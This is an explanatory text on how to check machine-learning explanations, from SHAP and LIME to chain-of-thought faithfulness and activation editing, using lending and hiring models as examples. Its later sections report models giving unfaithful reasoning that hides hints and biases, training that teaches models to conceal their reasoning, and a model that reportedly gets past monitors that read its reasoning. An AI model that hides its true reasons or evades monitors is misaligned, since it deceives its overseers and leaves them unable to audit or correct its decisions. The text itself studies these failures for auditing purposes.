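A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change that would alter the result. A calculator was enough to find such changes for the loan formula, but for an unreadable model, a program has to search for them by running the model on many altered applications. Somebody must decide what "smallest" means, since there is no natural way to compare one late payment with $13,000 of income. They must also exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) notes that the explanation is specific to one model. If the lender retrains the model while an applicant spends a year following the advice, the advice may no longer work.

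| Method | Question | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which simple formula imitates the model near this case? | The model, the case and the size of the neighbourhood |
| SHAP | How much of the difference from the baseline belongs to each variable? | The model, the case and the baseline |
| Gradient | How fast does the output change if one variable moves slightly? | The model and all other variables |
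| Integrated gradients | How much of the difference from the baseline builds up through each variable? | The model, the case, the baseline and the path between them |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that alters the result? | The model, the cut-off and the measure of size |

### Equal scores from different models

Suppose two lenders each estimate the risk of default from two yes-or-no factors, a recently missed payment and a new job. The numbers are invented.

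| | Neither factor | Either factor alone | Both factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Model 2 | 10% | 30% | 50% |

An applicant has both factors, and the baseline is a person with neither. In Model 1, the missed payment adds nothing if it comes first and 40 points if it comes after the new job, so its Shapley value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 40 = 20. In Model 2, it adds 20 points in either order, so its value is also 20. The new job scores 20 in both models too. Yet without the missed payment, the applicant's risk would be 10% in Model 1 and 30% in Model 2. If both lenders refuse anyone above 20%, she would then get the loan only from the lender using Model 1.

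Some of the other methods can distinguish the two models. Suppose the factors, a and b, can take any value between 0 and 1, and the risk is 10 + 40ab in Model 1 and 10 + 20a + 20b in Model 2. Integrated gradients gives each factor 20 points in both models, as SHAP did. The plain gradient at the applicant's own values is 40 in Model 1 and 20 in Model 2, which is exactly how far her risk would fall if she lost one factor. LIME's score in Model 1 can be anything from 20 to nearly 40, depending on how much weight it gives to the copy in which both factors are missing.

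*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a far more general result about methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate curves, one for each variable, each variable gets the score that its curve would get alone.

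The theorem assumes that the variable can take many values around the applicant's own, and that part of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and to follow straight-line pieces outside it, as moderately sized neural networks are. The two lenders' models illustrate the theorem but do not meet its assumptions, because each of their factors can only be yes or no.

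Under these assumptions, any behaviour near the applicant can occur with any score. The score depends partly on how the model treats the baseline, so changing the model far from the applicant can produce any desired score while leaving its behaviour near her unchanged. The same score for income can therefore come from a model in which a raise would lower her risk or from one in which it would increase it. Anyone who looks only at the scores cannot be sure of doing better than guessing which model they have. In the theorem, this limit is specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, where sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. Each is measured on the model for which the test does worst. A coin flip reaches the limit, with 50% on both.

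The additive lending model whose curve dropped after three late payments had the same problem. An applicant with three late payments would get a high positive score for them, although a fourth would have lowered her estimated risk. A score near zero can also mislead, because it does not show that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values close to zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

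The theorem is about the worst case, which real training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They moved single variables up and down by as much as 10% of their range and checked whether attributions could predict the direction of the change in output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

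The theorem does not cover every question. In a linear model, attributions correctly recover the effect of each variable. For a small enough change, the plain gradient is reliable. Developers can test larger changes by making them and running the model. In one example from Bilodeau and colleagues, the model has ten variables and its output cannot change faster than a known rate. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with more than 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. That many runs take little computation for a credit model but a lot for a large language model.

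Researchers can also drop one of the two properties. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness but keeps linearity, and builds its scores from functions so simple that there is no doubt how to explain them.

### Choosing the baseline

The loan applicant in the first example earned $40,000, had two late payments and used half of her credit limit. Her z is a weighted sum, so each SHAP score is the variable's weight multiplied by the difference between her value and the baseline's, as long as the variables are independent. The table shows her scores with three baselines, two of which are invented applicants.

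| Baseline | Income | Late payments | Share of limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on every variable | −1.2 | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| Average applicant: $60,000, 0.5 late payments, 40% of limit | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Typical approved applicant: $45,000, two late payments, 20% of limit | +0.15 | 0 | +0.6 |

With the same model, her income counts in her favour when the baseline is zero and against her when the baseline is the average applicant. The simple arithmetic that explained her refusal used the zero baseline, which compares her with a person who has no income. Hardly anyone would choose that comparison on purpose, but developers often use baselines of this kind, for example by setting every pixel of an image to black.

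An applicant who asks why she was refused a loan probably wants to know how she differs from people who got one. A developer looking for strange behaviour might prefer to compare her with the average applicant. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each variable's minimum than when it was zero, but both baselines often performed about as well as guessing. They note that nobody can tell in advance which baseline is right without detailed knowledge of the data and the model.

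### Variables that move together

Suppose a model uses an applicant's total debt and ignores her monthly repayments, which rise and fall almost exactly with the debt. Marginal SHAP fills in missing values from other applicants, regardless of what is already known about this one. It correctly gives repayments a score of zero, but it does so by running the model on people with $200,000 of debt and repayments of $50 a month, who do not exist and for whom the model's output may be arbitrary. Conditional SHAP fills in only values that fit what is already known. Because the debt can be inferred almost exactly from the repayments, each variable then gets about half the credit, even though the model never uses the repayments.

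Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither version is better in general, because the marginal version describes the model and the conditional version describes relationships in the data. Creators usually want to know what their model does, so the marginal version suits them better. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of weight and body mass index, where the marginal version can identify which of the two a model depends on. A regulator who suspects that home address stands in for place of birth may prefer the conditional version, because it can reveal that link. But *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both versions. The conditional version, for example, requires another model of how the variables are related.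 A chart labelled "SHAP" may show either version, because Lundberg and Lee defined the method conditionally and then assumed independent variables to simplify the calculation.

Correlation between variables also makes explanations change when developers retrain a model, as it does with readable models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report in *The Attribution Impossibility* that, in a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, SHAP can rank income first in about half of 20 retrainings and the ratio first in the rest. They proved that no ranking of such variables can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every variable in order. About equally accurate models can rely on the two variables in opposite order, so a ranking that reflects each model has to reverse. Of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability. *Hypothesis Class Determines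 Explanation* found that attributions differed even between models that agreed in their predictions.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting ties. This makes sense for claims about what matters in lending generally, which is what their rankings measure. It does not explain why one person was refused, because only one model made that decision. To explain a single refusal, developers do better to use only the model that made it and score closely related variables as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this approach with proofs.

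### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One remembered a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

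The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets and eight models. One model was a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk labels from seven variables. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings of these variables were negatively correlated for some defendants, meaning that the variables one method ranked higher tended to be ranked lower by the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 variables. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words the same rank. On images, LIME and SHAP, which both scored whole patches of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while the correlation between two gradient methods that scored single pixels was 0.001.

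Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. The gradient and SHAP gave different scores for Model 1, and both were correct because they measure different things. But people handle such conflicts badly. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements at work described how they resolved them. Seven relied on a favourite method or a rule of thumb, five had no solution, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. When participants had to choose between conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons they gave were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Intuition is a poor criterion for finding faults, because the explanation that reveals a fault is often surprising.

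Since then, researchers have explained the disagreements better than they have removed them. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes them to how methods treat variables that act jointly, as in Model 1, and variables that are correlated. It divides the data into regions where joint effects and correlations matter as little as possible, so that the methods agree more within each region. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many conflicts to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting those choices. But *XALIGN* (October 2026) still reports that LIME and two ways of calculating SHAP don't always agree on the direction or size of a variable's effect, and it treats agreement across methods as the most informative result. Even agreement is limited evidence, since SHAP and integrated gradients agreed perfectly about the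 two lenders' models but did not distinguish between them.

### Explanations that hardly depend on the model

Explanations of image models usually take the form of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered. People tend to judge a map by whether it highlights something sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the output and working backwards, and looked at how the maps changed. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They used a large network that recognises everyday objects and smaller ones that recognise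 handwritten digits and items of clothing.

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed, since their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same even after the researchers randomised all the parameters, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost immediately, but a viewer could still make out the bird from the original picture. A doctor could easily find such a map of a scan convincing even though it mostly shows the outline of an organ.

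A method that passes can still be wrong, because its maps may change from one wrong answer to another. Failure is also less conclusive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed modified tests that used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label. Researchers still use the original test as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to a new type of image model. The test can also be used on data in tables. A lender can shuffle its records of who repaid, retrain the model and see whether the attribution chart changes.

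### Where attributions help

Attributions have a better record in debugging when the question is narrow and somebody checks the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which all the wolves and none of the huskies had snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the pictures again without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change.

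In another experiment, people used LIME to repair a model that sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. The model was 94% accurate, but it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared in message headers and almost always in the atheism group. On web pages about the same subjects, its accuracy was only 57%. Ribeiro and colleagues showed LIME's explanations to people with no training in machine learning and asked them to mark words the model should ignore. After three rounds of deleting words and retraining, the model did much better on the web pages, which the participants had not seen. Each series of three rounds took about 11 minutes.

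In these experiments, LIME only had to suggest a possible fault. The model's accuracy on new pages showed that the repair worked, whether or not LIME's scores were right. Developers often misread attribution charts, but a check of this kind can expose their mistakes. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge all explanations in roughly this way, by naming a concrete action, carrying it out and comparing the result with what simpler methods achieve. Checking matters even more for outsiders, because a company can build a model so that explanations like LIME's look innocent.

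### From an explanation to a test

Developers can use these methods safely if they treat each explanation as a prediction about the model and test it.

1. **Fix the question.** "Why did we refuse her?" is too broad. "Would this model have approved her with one late payment instead of two?" has a yes-or-no answer.
2. **Choose the method.** If the question already names a change, the developer can skip the explanation and make the change. A counterfactual search suits someone who wants to know what would alter the result. With hundreds of variables and no suspect, LIME or a gradient can produce a shortlist for small changes, and SHAP can do so for a comparison with a particular group. The developer should record the baseline or neighbourhood, and how the method treats correlated variables.
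3. **Run the paired change that the explanation predicts.** The developer writes down the expected result first, then runs the pair, many times over if the model is a language model. Variables that move together in reality, such as debt and repayments, should change together, unless the question is which of them the model uses. If the result does not match the prediction, the explanation is wrong for this purpose, however sensible it looked.

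When two variables both score high, the developer should run the model with both, with each one alone and with neither, because a single pair of runs is not enough. For the applicant with the missed payment and the new job, those four runs would show whether removing just one factor would get her the loan.

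## Checking the reasons a language model gives

Many language models write out steps before they answer. The developers of a hiring tool can read these steps, called stated reasoning or chain of thought, to find out why an application got a 4. This takes far less work than rerunning the model thousands of times with words deleted. AI companies also read their own models' reasoning, often with a second language model, to catch rule-breaking that the final answer doesn't reveal. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google finds this one of its most effective monitoring techniques.

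A language model produces text one piece at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes input for the next piece. If it writes that an applicant's debts come to 45% of her income, it can use that number in later steps, so the written reasoning may help produce the decision. But the model can also use information in its activations without writing it down. Training doesn't necessarily correct this, because developers mostly reward good answers, and a model can reach a good answer while giving an incomplete account of how it got there. Stated reasoning can therefore be unfaithful even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a model might call debts of 45% of income "manageable" for one applicant and "too high" for another because of something else in their applications that it doesn't mention.

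### Hints that models use but don't mention

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions that nudged them towards a particular answer. In one version, every worked example before the question had (A) as its correct answer. Such nudges lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points across 13 types of task. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers, and only one of the 426 arguments the researchers read mentioned the nudge.

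Models trained to reason at length did better but still did poorly. According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, in April 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave two such models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often gave false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the hints.

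A model's written reasoning can still have value when it leaves out a hint. Exame also reports a reply by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. This matters for judging whether a model used its written steps, but it is less reassuring for a lender. If the reasoning changes with an applicant's religion but discusses only her debts, it gives a misleading account of the decision, even if the model used every step.

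Asking for reasons can also change the decision. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and six other language models whether they would hire the people described in 120 résumés. When the prompt also asked for a reason, the models were 15% to 40% less likely to hire, depending on the rest of the prompt. So if a vendor's tool normally returns only a rating, the vendor can't explain a past rating by resubmitting the application and asking for reasons, because the model may use a different rule the second time.

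### Searching for unstated factors

Nobody can find a missing factor by reading one response, but a paired-change test can reveal it if the developer also checks whether the reasoning mentions the change. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this procedure, using language models for most of the work:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes factors that might affect the decision, such as gender or a formal writing style. It doesn't see any of the tested model's responses.
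2. For each factor, a language model writes two versions of many applications, one that adds or strengthens the factor and one that removes or weakens it. Another check discards factors whose versions also differ in other ways. It removed 42% of the candidates.
3. The tested model decides on both versions, and the program counts the pairs in which the decisions differ.
4. A language model reads the reasoning in those pairs and judges whether it cites the factor as a reason. Merely repeating a detail from the application doesn't count. If the reasoning cites the factor in more than 30% of the pairs, the program drops it, because the model is fairly open about it.
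5. The program tests whether the remaining differences are too large to be chance, and sets a stricter standard the more factors it has tested.

To save computing, the program first skips any factor that the model's ordinary responses already cite more than 30% of the time. It also starts with a small set of applications and adds more in stages. It stops early when a result is clear or a factor has almost no chance of passing, which saves about a third of the runs.

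In one of the loan tests, the two versions of each application differed in a single sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. It mentioned religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one example, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

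The following counts are invented to match the size of this effect:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same decision on both versions | 2,145 |
| Approved only with the minority religion | 224 |
| Approved only without it | 131 |

Pairs with the same decision add equally to both approval rates, so only the other 355 affect the difference:

(224 − 131) / 2,500 = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points

If religion made no difference, a changed decision would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The 355 pairs would then split almost evenly, and the gap between the two counts would typically be around √355, or 19. Here it is 93, almost five times as large. McNemar's test, which statisticians designed for paired yes-or-no results, squares this ratio:

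(224 − 131)² / (224 + 131) = 8,649 / 355 ≈ 24

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value above 24 about once in a million.

A 5% limit is too loose for a program that tests many factors. With 50 factors that have no effect, it would produce at least one false alarm 92% of the time, assuming the tests are independent. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the 5% by the number of factors (a Bonferroni correction). For 50 factors the limit becomes 0.1%, so McNemar's statistic has to exceed 10.8, which it easily does for religion.

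The result applies to applicants in general and doesn't show why any one of them was refused. The researchers ran each version only once, so some decisions might have changed by chance even if the two versions had been identical. If chance explains 131 changes in each direction, religion explains the other 93, or 26% of the total. A model that cited religion in exactly those pairs would still fall below the 30% limit. The limit is therefore easier to fall below than it looks, although the reported rate of 12.4% is lower than 26% too.

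### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models: two sizes of Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The models decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students. The table gives the number of models in which each unstated factor raised the chance of a favourable decision.

| Task | Applications | Being a woman | Belonging to a minority | Other factors |
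|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 | 5 | Speaking Spanish: 1 |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 | 2 | Good English: 3; formal tone: 2 |
| Admissions | 1,500 | 3 | 4 | None |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every unstated gender effect favoured women, and every unstated race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. In hiring, the race effect came from names and affiliations that suggested the candidate was Black. The models tested are from 2025, so the numbers may not hold for current ones, but developers can run the same test on any model.

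Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. A lender might defend a preference for good English if borrowers have to understand a contract, but it would struggle to justify refusing an applicant because she wrote informally. It can't debate whether such a preference is fair until it knows that tone affects the decisions, and nobody had instructed the Gemma models to reward a formal tone.

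The researchers also tested their method on planted biases. They instructed the larger Gemma model to favour or penalise 20 factors, either openly or without mentioning the factor in its reasoning. The program found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly dropped all 40 open ones. It missed six because the model that checked the reasoning mistook ordinary financial terms for a mention of the factor. This is a good result, but it covers only factors that the researchers had thought of. A hiring vendor should add other factors it suspects, such as career breaks, to the list.

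Grok had few unstated biases, and none in admissions. Of 30 factors that the program flagged in the other six models, it dropped 17 for Grok because their effects weren't statistically significant and 10 because Grok's responses mentioned them. Grok's responses discuss demographic details far more often than the other models' do. For one factor related to race, 67.5% of its ordinary responses did so, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. In loan decisions, its responses often called such details irrelevant. The method counts this as a mention and drops the factor without checking whether it affected the decision. Creators should test these factors too, since a false claim that a detail was irrelevant could mislead them more than no mention of it.

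### Hiring tests with realistic details

A model can pass a simple test for bias and fail a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés that differed only in signs of race and gender, such as names. With a short prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models showed little bias. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location, a description of its culture from its careers page, and a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Even with the instruction not to discriminate still in place, interview rates differed by up to 12%. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

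These gaps didn't show in the models' reasoning, which justified the decisions in neutral terms. Removing names didn't fully solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Some versions named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory. The college alone was enough to bias the models. The bias shrank when the researchers edited activations associated with race, which supports their explanation that the models inferred race from the college, although a college can also suggest prestige or a region.

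*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference for women in a Japanese setting. The researchers converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female names. Five models scored the candidates for jobs as finance managers, secretaries, doctors and nurses. Candidates with female names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five models. The preference appeared in all four jobs, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues had used only a software engineering job and couldn't rule out that the preference they found depended on the occupation.

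In the Japanese study, an instruction to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, whereas removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect. But GPT-4o refused to process 42% of the anonymised applications, because the program that hid the names clashed with the model's content filter. A vendor that wants to use either fix has to test it in the complete system, with the employer's actual instructions and the documents that applicants submit.

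### How training can hide a factor

A model trained not to write objectionable reasons may still act on them. Suppose a hiring vendor notices that its model's reasoning refers to applicants' ages, and penalises such references during reinforcement learning. If the penalty depends only on the text, the model can avoid it either by ignoring age or by using age without mentioning it. The reasoning will look better in both cases, so the vendor needs a paired-change test, perhaps with different years of graduation, to find out which has happened.

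Any reward or penalty for what a model writes in its reasoning risks teaching it to hide its true reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues cite research by Emmons and colleagues (2025) showing that models can learn to do this. Google says that it avoids training its models against the monitors that read their reasoning, according to thezvi, who suggests that indirect pressure may also be making reasoning harder to monitor. For example, a developer who rewards tactful final answers might also make the reasoning more tactful. Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model state its biases. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which developers had trained to reason at length, with a related model that lacked this training, and both had the same number of unstated biases on the loan task.

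### When the reasoning is more informative

Stated reasoning is better evidence when the model can't do the task without it. Arcuschin and colleagues credit Emmons and colleagues with distinguishing reasoning that is part of the computation from reasoning that justifies an answer afterwards. Suppose a welfare agency uses a language model to work out a benefit from twelve months of irregular income, with different exemptions for rent and childcare. If the model can't keep all the intermediate amounts in its activations, it has to write some of them down, and a caseworker can check them. The agency can also change one written amount and let the model continue from there. If the benefit changes accordingly, the model was using that step.

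A model has less freedom to leave things out of its written reasoning when it needs that reasoning to solve the problem. Google's latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, provides some support for this view. According to thezvi, it can often get past monitors that read its reasoning when it has an incentive to, but hiding its reasoning makes it worse at hard tasks.

Many decisions about people are much easier than that. A model can probably decide whether to approve a loan from a short profile without writing out any reasoning. Even a model that needs written steps can leave out some of what influences them. In the welfare example, the arithmetic might be entirely faithful while a claimant's name affects whether the model accepts a doubtful receipt. The caseworker would see the accepted receipt in the calculation but not the effect of the name.

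Reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse. In a simulated security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the model's actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, according to Exame. OpenAI's documentation doesn't include the number of records compared or the reason the monitor got worse. Plausible reasoning from GPT-6 Astra may have persuaded the monitor, or the two related models may have shared the same blind spots. Other researchers found cases where reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not. Companies that use one model to check another's reasons therefore need to measure whether those reasons help.

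### Newer models write down less

Models need to write out their steps for fewer and fewer tasks. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), a study by a team at OpenAI, examines how well models can solve problems without writing out steps and control what they write in their reasoning. Both abilities could make the reasoning less useful to a monitor. The first improves with some changes in architecture and with better base models (the models produced by the initial training on text). Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can improve the second. Pachocki considers both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

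Developers judge base models partly by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at working without written reasoning. Companies try to lower perplexity to build better models, so they may unintentionally reduce the value of stated reasoning.

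GPT-6 Astra's architecture lets it go over a problem repeatedly before it answers. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* calls this recurrent depth and reports that OpenAI has found the model's reasoning harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a broader trend in which several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening in pre-release tests.

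Greater control over written reasoning doesn't prove that a model is deceiving anyone. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the OpenAI researchers found that models with more control were no better at evading monitors in separate tests. The magazine also reports earlier OpenAI work in which a smaller model with long reasoning sometimes matched a stronger model with short reasoning. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing. A lender could reasonably accept the extra computing if it wants written steps that its staff can check.

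Paired-change tests avoid much of this problem, because they compare decisions and don't require the model to write anything.

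## Examining what happens inside a neural network

A paired-change test can show that a hiring tool gives higher ratings to applicants with certain names, but not how the names affect the ratings. To find out, developers can record a model's activations while it processes an application and look for internal features, which are patterns that stand for something. A vendor can record and change every activation if it runs an open model such as Gemma or Mistral on its own computers, but it can't record them if it rents GPT-4o or Claude over the internet.

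### Directions and neurons

At each layer, a language model turns each piece of text into a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Researchers treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and they have found that many concepts correspond to directions in that space. For example, the further an activation lies along the direction for French, the more strongly the text relates to French. To find the direction for a concept, researchers average the activations for many texts that involve it and subtract the average for similar texts that don't. A linear probe is a simple formula that measures how far a new activation lies along a direction.

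A neural network would be easier to interpret if each neuron, a unit that computes one activation, stood for one concept. Researchers looked for such neurons, such as one that always fired for cats, but soon gave up, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026). In a well-known early image model, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

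The usual explanation has been superposition, which means that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept by a combination of neurons. In Astral Codex Ten's example, neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons could represent three concepts without being combined, but 100 neurons form 4,950 different pairs (100 × 99 / 2). However, if a text mentions a cat on a chair, all three neurons fire, and bread seems to be present too. The scheme therefore works only if few concepts are present at the same time, which is true of most texts.

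### Editing out race and gender

A probe may show that a model's activations contain an applicant's race, but the model doesn't necessarily use that information. To test whether it does, Karvonen and Marks changed the activations of four open models that showed bias when prompts included realistic details about the employer. In Mistral Small, for example, those details had raised the gap between Black and White candidates' interview rates from 2% to 11%.

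To find the directions for race and gender, they used artificial scenarios about hiring, credit and similar decisions rather than the résumés on which they later tested the models. For each direction, the calculation has three steps:

u = (mean₁ − mean₂) / ‖mean₁ − mean₂‖

m = ½ × (mean₁ · u + mean₂ · u)

v′ = v − (v · u − m) × u

In the first step, mean₁ and mean₂ are the average activations for the two groups, and dividing their difference by its length gives a direction u of length 1. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, which gives an activation's position along u. The second step finds the midpoint m between the two groups' positions. The third step moves a new applicant's activation v along u to that midpoint.

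Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 6) for one group and (1, 2) for the other. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The groups' average positions along u are 7.2 and 2.2, and the midpoint is 4.7. A new applicant's activation is (6.5, 3.5), so her position is 6.7, which is 2 above the midpoint. The edit subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and produces (5.3, 1.9), whose position is 4.7. The edit moves every applicant in either group to 4.7 along this line and leaves the part of the activation at right angles to the line unchanged.

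Karvonen and Marks also adjusted for how much each number normally varies. They applied the edit for race and gender at every layer and for every piece of text, both while the model read the application and while it answered. When they earlier tried removing the directions completely instead of moving activations to the midpoint, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers.

After the edit, the remaining bias was typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. To measure any loss in general performance, the researchers tested the models with and without the edit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

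| Model | Score without the edit | Points lost with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 3.7 |

A vendor would hardly notice the loss in the first two models. The 3.7-point loss in the smallest model is large enough that a vendor should check whether it still reads applications properly.

The edit shows that something along these directions caused most of the bias. Scrambling the models' judgement might also have closed the gaps, but it would probably have changed how many people the models accepted. In settings where the models had not been biased, the edit changed their average acceptance rate by at most 1.8%.

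It is less certain that the "something" is race or gender itself. The race direction contains whatever differs on average between the two sets of scenarios, and a name can also hint at age, class or region. But Karvonen and Marks found the direction without using college names, and the edit still reduced the bias from them, so race is the most plausible explanation. They tested only Black and White candidates and only men and women, so a vendor worried about age or disability has to find and test those directions itself.

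Most of the hiring decision remains unexplained. The edit doesn't show how a model weighs experience against qualifications, or why it favoured Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the preference came from phrases about diversity in Meta's description of its culture, which they had included in some prompts. When they removed the phrases and retested three commercial models, the preference was about as strong as before. A small average gap also doesn't show that the edited model treats each person correctly. If an applicant's result changes with the edit, the vendor knows that these directions mattered in her case, but still has to find out whether the other reasons for the decision were good.

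### Looking for features that nobody suspected

Developers can average and subtract only if they already have a concept in mind. To search for others, they can train a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that breaks each activation down into a few features from a long list. It then rebuilds the activation from those features:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation and b is a constant. Each d is the direction of one feature, and stays the same for all texts. Each f is the strength of that feature in this particular activation, and can be zero or positive. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over a large number of recorded activations:

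‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part is the squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one. The second part is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Together, they train the autoencoder to rebuild the activation accurately from few features. The directions must have a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller.

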